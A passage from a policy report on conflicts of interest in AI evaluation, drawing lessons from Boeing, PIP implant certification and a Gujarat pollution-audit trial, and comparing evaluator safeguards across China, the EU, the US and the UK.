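The Boeing case shows the risk of letting a manufacturer's employees approve its product for the regulator, which goes further than anything CAISI or AISI does. The closest AI equivalent is the EU rule that lets most makers of high-risk AI check their own systems, although the makers' employees don't act for a regulator. The part of the case most relevant to standards is the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. An inspector who relied on it would have accepted an unsafe assumption in good faith, while Boeing had evidence against it that the FAA lacked. AI developers may likewise have evidence that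 a standards committee lacks when it has to decide how users will behave.

### Medical devices: a certifier that announced its visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in many countries. Under EU law it needed a notified body to approve its quality system, and in 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

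TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. It said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but an unannounced visit or a check of PIP's silicone purchases could have exposed the deception.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but that it had to do everything necessary to meet its obligations if there were signs that a device broke the rules. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left national law to decide when they must pay compensation.

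National courts differed on whether certifiers were liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but ruled in a health insurer's case in February 2020 that certifiers can in principle be liable. French judges disagreed for years, until the Paris appeal court found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards some of the women.

The EU changed the rules faster than the courts decided the cases. In 2013 the Commission recommended surprise audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made them compulsory but required only one every five years. Certifiers must also test samples, and a lead auditor may normally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row. Officials from other member states and the Commission now help assess the certifiers themselves.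 These stricter checks reduced the number of certifiers, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few certifiers.

PIP's silicone was plainly not what it had declared, so the failure was in the checking rather than in a biased standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves the same gap as TÜV Rheinland's approval, because both cover a company's procedures rather than its product. Surprise tests on the version of an AI model that customers use would be much cheaper than surprise visits to a factory.

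After the EU's reforms, manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The trial in Gujarat tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

### Pollution audits: a randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 many polluting factories in Gujarat have had to commission a yearly audit. The auditor measures pollution in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a typical factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

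Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the relevant kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at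 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. The clearest results concern suspended particles, a form of air pollution with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
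| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but the re-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass for any pollutant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

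The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. This pattern fits the idea that accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

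The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

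The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four at once. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Random assignment on its own might have failed if the fee had been too low to pay for real measurements, and higher fees without re-checks might only have made the auditors richer. The trial lasted just two years, and re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

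The trial tested the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. It did not test the effect of who writes the standard, because the auditors had no part in setting the pollution limits, which were the same for both groups. The researchers also considered whether the limits had been set so that plants could just meet them, which could also explain why so many readings were just below the limit. The re-checks ruled this out, because the true readings did not cluster there.

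A regulator with AI test scores could use the same method. If reported scores cluster just above a 90% pass mark, developers may have trained their models until they barely passed, or testers may have been generous. Testing a random fifth of the models on fresh questions would help show which happened.

The payment reform would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, while only a few companies make the most advanced models and few outsiders can test them. An evaluator may also need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning takes a lot of effort, but this would also give an evaluator time to grow close to the company.

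Measuring how the choice of drafters affects a test would take a separate trial. A regulator could ask two committees, one with developers on it and one without, to write a test for the same risk, and then have one laboratory apply both tests to the same models. This would need far fewer resources than the trial in Gujarat, because a laboratory can run a model through two tests in a few days. It would also need a third test that neither committee had seen, to show which of the two gave more accurate results.

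## Which safeguards protect the evaluator, and how the four systems compare

The reform in Gujarat dealt with auditors who depended on the factories they audited. An AI evaluator that also drafts standards has further reasons to be lenient, and these would remain even if a neutral fund paid it, because it could still be judging systems against standards it helped write. Eight safeguards come up repeatedly in law, certification practice and recent proposals, and each addresses only some causes of bias.

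### Separating drafters from judges

Separation is meant to counter the self-review threat. The strictest version puts the two jobs in different organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make this a principle in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*: "Those who set rules do not apply them." These verification organisations are private bodies that several US states want to license to check AI systems. Lawmakers would decide which risks need checking, standards bodies would write the criteria, and the verifiers would only test. Regulators, courts and buyers would decide what a finding means for a product.

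The drawback is that the committee loses the people who know which tests work. Kalkar and colleagues would recover some of that knowledge by sending standards bodies anonymous, combined results from many evaluations, including recurring failures. But those people still wouldn't be in the meeting to object when a company proposes weak wording.

Separating units or individuals within one organisation is cheaper than using separate organisations. CESI, for example, could keep the staff who draft standards away from LMBench. This safeguard fails if one director runs both units and decides everyone's promotion.

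The international rules for certifiers require some separation of roles, but not between writing standards and certifying against them. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, a certifier must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. Whoever makes the certification decision must have had no part in the testing. The certifier also needs a mechanism, such as an outside committee, through which interested parties can comment on its impartiality. If managers ignore the committee's advice, it can report this to the accreditor.

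None of these prohibitions covers standards work. ISO/IEC 17065 notes that the "scheme owner", who writes and maintains the rules of a certification scheme, can be the certifier itself. A careful certifier could still treat its seat on a committee as a risk to manage, and an accreditor could question one that didn't. The standard has stronger safeguards against vague clauses. If a requirement needs explaining, impartial and competent people must write the explanation, and the certifier must supply it on request. A certifier that did this properly would share much of the private knowledge its staff had gained in committee.

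ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements, largely about auditors' competence in AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists all of the accountants' five threats except advocacy. Its example of self-review is a certifier auditing a client it has advised, but it does not mention a certifier that helped to write the requirements. BSI can therefore vote on an AI management standard through one company, certify against it through another, and comply with both sets of rules.

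### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can switch to another after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. One weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, just as it can decline to register for CAICT's tests. The clearinghouse could also be exposed to the growing partisan influence on federal agencies that Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn about. CAISSI's experience in 2026 supports their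 concern.

Kalkar and colleagues want to require developers, and eventually companies that use AI, to pay into a pooled fund. An administrator with its own governing body would choose the verifiers and pay them from the fund. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement. The administrator would pay verifiers for reaching milestones, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and it wouldn't see their findings. The Gujarat trial instead paid auditors for accuracy, which requires re-tests to show who was accurate.

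The authors acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs do not exist yet. Two of the four authors disclose that they run a testing forum that the paper recommends as a model. Even people who propose separating rule-writers from testers come from the same small field as both groups.

A third plan, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, start the common fund. That would probably be the quickest to set up, but it would let the companies design the fund that pays their examiners.

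Illinois has mandated audits without a fund. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer hires the auditor, so it can choose the one it prefers. In their summary of the law, Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but that the law does not specify who designates them. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees is not literally financially independent of it, so the phrase presumably refers to ownership and other business. Neither condition would exclude an auditor who had helped to write the audit criteria.

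California took the opposite approach in September 2026 with SB 813. A state agency will designate verifiers that can show expertise and independence, but developers don't have to hire one.

Connecticut is trying a third arrangement, in which companies that pass a voluntary check can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This makes passing more valuable to them and lenient verifiers more attractive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

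### Recusal, cooling-off and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Recusal keeps people out of decisions in which they have a stake, and a cooling-off period keeps them out for some time after the stake ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. These restrictions are a heavy burden because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff.

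Evaluators have written some safeguards themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time to do the work, and that they be free to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. The developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and anyone who holds shares in the company being tested, or whose close family does, should step aside.

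The Forum's members evaluate AI companies, and they also wrote AEF-1, which contains criteria the public can use to judge the members themselves. They therefore had a stake in how strict the criteria were, just as Baidu had a stake in China's testing standard. Evaluators also fill in the checklist themselves.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized AEF-1 on 3 December 2026 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He first objects to a checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, recently consulted for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

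Bak-Coleman cites a case in which METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 while one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, in the document Bak-Coleman links to, but anyone who relied on the checklist alone would have been misled. The rule for US government employees is stricter. Federal law bars them from official matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, so a CAISI tester in the same position would have had to step aside or get a waiver.

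The second complaint is about rivals. AEF-1 prohibits the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly prohibit the developer's competitors from doing so, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Whether Anthropic still holds the stake, or has any control over Goodfire, is not public. A rival's influence would probably bias an evaluator towards harshness, as it might have when Ant Group helped to test DeepSeek.

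Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' worries about future access, which no question on the checklist would reveal. A better question wouldn't help much, since every evaluator who works by invitation would have to answer yes. The remedy has to come from outside the evaluator, through a right of access or a neutral body that assigns the work.

The last complaint is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator take money from donors without disclosing their stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman holds METR to the test in its own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

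An evaluator that refuses company fees needs other funding, which for most of these groups is philanthropy. A donor who owns AI shares may want the industry to look safe, and one who gives out of fear of AI may want it to look dangerous, so nobody can predict the direction of the bias from the donation alone. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than the evidence, because the posts document relationships but do not identify a finding that changed because of one.

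People involved with the Forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. No public reply to the second is known. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further than AEF-1 on ties to rival companies. It calls for embedded evaluators to be free of ownership, governance or other significant business ties with any frontier AI company. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings. It does not specifically address job offers or donors' shareholdings.

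Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years and about current job talks, and publish the answers, without excluding anyone from a test. A compulsory cooling-off period would be a greater burden, since a small evaluator might be unable to use its best people to test the companies they know best.

### A public drafting record

A drafting record is the only safeguard that lets outsiders see how a committee chose the scope and pass mark. NIST's rules for cryptographic standards are a good model, though an AI committee could keep a simpler record. For each substantive change, it could note which organisation proposed it, the reason and evidence given, and who objected. Publishing these notes only when the standard is finished would let members negotiate in private.

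Companies might share less about their products if their reasons were made public, so the committee would need a way to summarise confidential evidence. The greater risk is that members agree on a change outside the meeting and the minutes record only the result. A rule that no change takes effect without a written reason would help, because even an invented reason can be checked against later evidence.

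### Public standards, secret questions

If the requirements are public but the test questions are secret, anyone can criticise the standard and developers can't train on the questions. But if the tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read them.

The size of the question bank determines how much a leak matters. Take the model from the earlier example, which answers acceptably 89% of the time, needs 900 out of 1,000, and has a 17% chance of passing. Suppose it fails, and its maker trains it to answer those 1,000 questions perfectly. The tester then draws another 1,000 at random from the same bank:

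| Questions in the bank | Old questions in the new test, on average | Chance of passing the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20% |

A tester with a small question bank has to replace it after almost every test, and writing good questions is expensive. The Chinese alliance's bank of 5.5 million items would be ample, as long as the alliance's members can't browse it.

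Another safeguard is to hide the test questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has mostly focused on protecting developers' secrets, and that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust unless evaluators have privacy too.

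Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from spotting badly written ones. Testers could publish each set once they retire it, as many examination boards do.

### A second evaluator

Re-testing by a second laboratory addresses problems that arise after the standard is published, such as generous grading and unrecorded extra attempts. It doesn't correct a lenient standard, because the second laboratory would follow the same one.

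Chance also makes a single re-test hard to interpret. If the first evaluator wrongly passed the 89% model, a fresh test of 1,000 questions will fail it about 83% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 91%, which deserves to pass, will also fail a re-test about one time in eight. Repeated disagreements in the same direction are therefore much stronger evidence against the first laboratory than a single one.

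The Gujarat researchers had the colleges re-check a random fifth of readings, which works when there are many readings. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes ten models like the 89% one in a year, and a second laboratory re-tests a random fifth of all passes. The chance that at least one of the ten fails a re-test is about 84%, but it falls to about 30% if the evaluator wrongly passes only two. National programmes that judge a dozen models a year should therefore re-test all of them, which is probably feasible because the automated part of a test takes days.

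### Accreditation and appeal

An accreditor checks whether the evaluator is competent and follows impartiality rules, so it can catch bad procedures that no single test would reveal. Kalkar and colleagues want the overseer of verifiers to inspect a mix of evaluations: some chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that draw credible complaints. Verifiers with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. Accreditors can also fail by checking paperwork while ignoring what happens in the laboratory.

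Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about access to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides, and disputes about findings to a panel of verifiers who took no part in the original work. Appeals mainly correct wrongful failures, however, because a company that passes too easily won't appeal, and the customers who would be harmed rarely know there is anything to contest. An appeal system without re-testing may therefore make evaluators more lenient, since only the failing results are reviewed. Letting buyers and consumer groups challenge a pass would reduce this imbalance.

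### A legal right of access

An evaluator with a legal right to examine a system doesn't have to stay on good terms with the system's maker to get access. The strongest example is in the EU, where the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, draft rules would specify that the Commission's access includes a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Institute says settling this in advance would reduce the risk of long court battles.

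A contract can protect the evaluator instead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access if the assessors find something worrying. They also warn that assessors could become less independent if the developer has too much control over their notes.

METR's work with Anthropic shows the terms evaluators currently accept. For the summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) took no payment and drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. The evidence was mainly information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact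 any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence. Readers know the redacted evidence exists but can't check METR's interpretation of it.

A right to see a system would therefore need to come with a right to report on it. As a useful fallback, Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. A company that withheld information would then get a published non-pass instead of no published result.

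Evaluators also need computers to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects. Projects whose leaders designed the evaluation but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. In joint tests by the international network of government institutes, Kenya's staff built tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. A country with a legal right of access but no computers would still depend on someone else's laboratory to run the tests.

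### The four systems compared

In the table, "present" means that a binding rule covers the evaluator's ordinary work, "partial" means that a rule or practice covers some of it, and "unknown" means that public information is not enough to tell. The columns refer to CESI and CAICT in China, notified bodies under the AI Act in the EU, CAISSI in the United States and AISI in Britain.

| Safeguard | China | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
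|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating drafting from verdicts | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Selection and payment out of the company's hands | Unknown | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Recusal and cooling-off | Unknown | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Public drafting record | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Public standard, secret test items | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
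| Re-testing by a second evaluator | Unknown | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Accreditation and appeal | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Legal right of access | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent |

**China** names the organisations that draft its standards and accredits laboratories, but CESI both drafts standards and judges compliance with them. The internet regulator has the power to demand information, but the two institutes do not.

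**The European Union** has the strongest rules on designation, appeal and access, but the obligations for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Makers also choose and pay their notified bodies, and the committee's minutes aren't public.

**The United States** pays for CAISSI's tests from public funds and applies federal ethics law to its staff, and NIST has invited comments on outlines of its zero drafts. But developers choose whether to submit a model, and CAISSI no longer publishes its results. Drafting and testing are also not fully separate outside government. CAISSI once agreed to develop test methods with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to developers, and Scale planned to offer tests based on those methods. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

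**The United Kingdom**'s system resembles that of the United States, with more money and open publication. But AISI has no right to see a model, and it has published no record of its best-practice work with developers. UKAS does, however, accredit BSI's certification business.

The marks shouldn't be added up, because the same safeguard can matter more for one body than for another. A legal right of access helps AISI more than an appeals procedure would, because AISI doesn't issue passes and so has no pass decisions to appeal. Separation and a published pass mark would matter more for CESI, which does issue passes.

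### A team of ten

Suppose three of the ten people on a testing institute's team sat on the committee that wrote the standard. The team has to test a chatbot whose maker was also on that committee. To pass, the chatbot must give acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions.

Two of the seven who did not draft the standard should design the test by choosing the questions and writing the grading instructions. The three drafters should still contribute, because they know what each clause was for. They can explain the clauses in a note before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, and the institute can send the same note to every company it tests. They can also comment on the questions, but not vote on them. American heart associations use a similar rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines, according to Bak-Coleman. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote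 on the recommendations it affects.

The designers then lock the questions and instructions. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes this practice for assessments of clinical AI, where assessors finalize the scoring criteria before they review any output. The applicant may correct factual errors but does not control the ratings.

The other four of the seven should grade the answers. Two of them should grade each answer separately, without being told which company made the model. At two minutes an answer, grading would take about 67 hours, or 17 hours for each grader. If the three drafters also graded, each person would work about 9.5 hours, so excluding the drafters adds about one working day for each of the four graders.

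The seventh person, who neither designed nor graded the test, signs off. ISO/IEC 17065 requires this separation between testing and decision, but it would allow one of the drafters to sign. If the head of the team is a drafter, the head should hand the decision to someone else, and a manager outside the team should handle the signatory's next appraisal.

Now suppose the chatbot scores 897. One of the drafters says the committee meant to count overcautious refusals as acceptable, which would raise the score to 904, but the published text doesn't mention refusals. The signatory should fail the chatbot under the text as written, because passing it immediately would reward the company for having helped to draft the standard. The signatory should also record the drafter's comment and ask the committee to clarify the clause for everyone. If the committee agrees, the institute can retest the chatbot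 under the clarified text, along with any other model that failed for the same reason.

The two designers should also add perhaps 100 questions about risks the standard omits. These questions would not affect whether a system passes, and the institute would publish the results separately, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for any test outside the original plan.

The team can lose three more people, for example because they used to work for the company, and still have one designer, two graders and a signatory. If a fourth has to step aside, another laboratory should do the test. Any appeal should go outside the institute from the start, since everyone on the team will have designed, graded, signed or advised.
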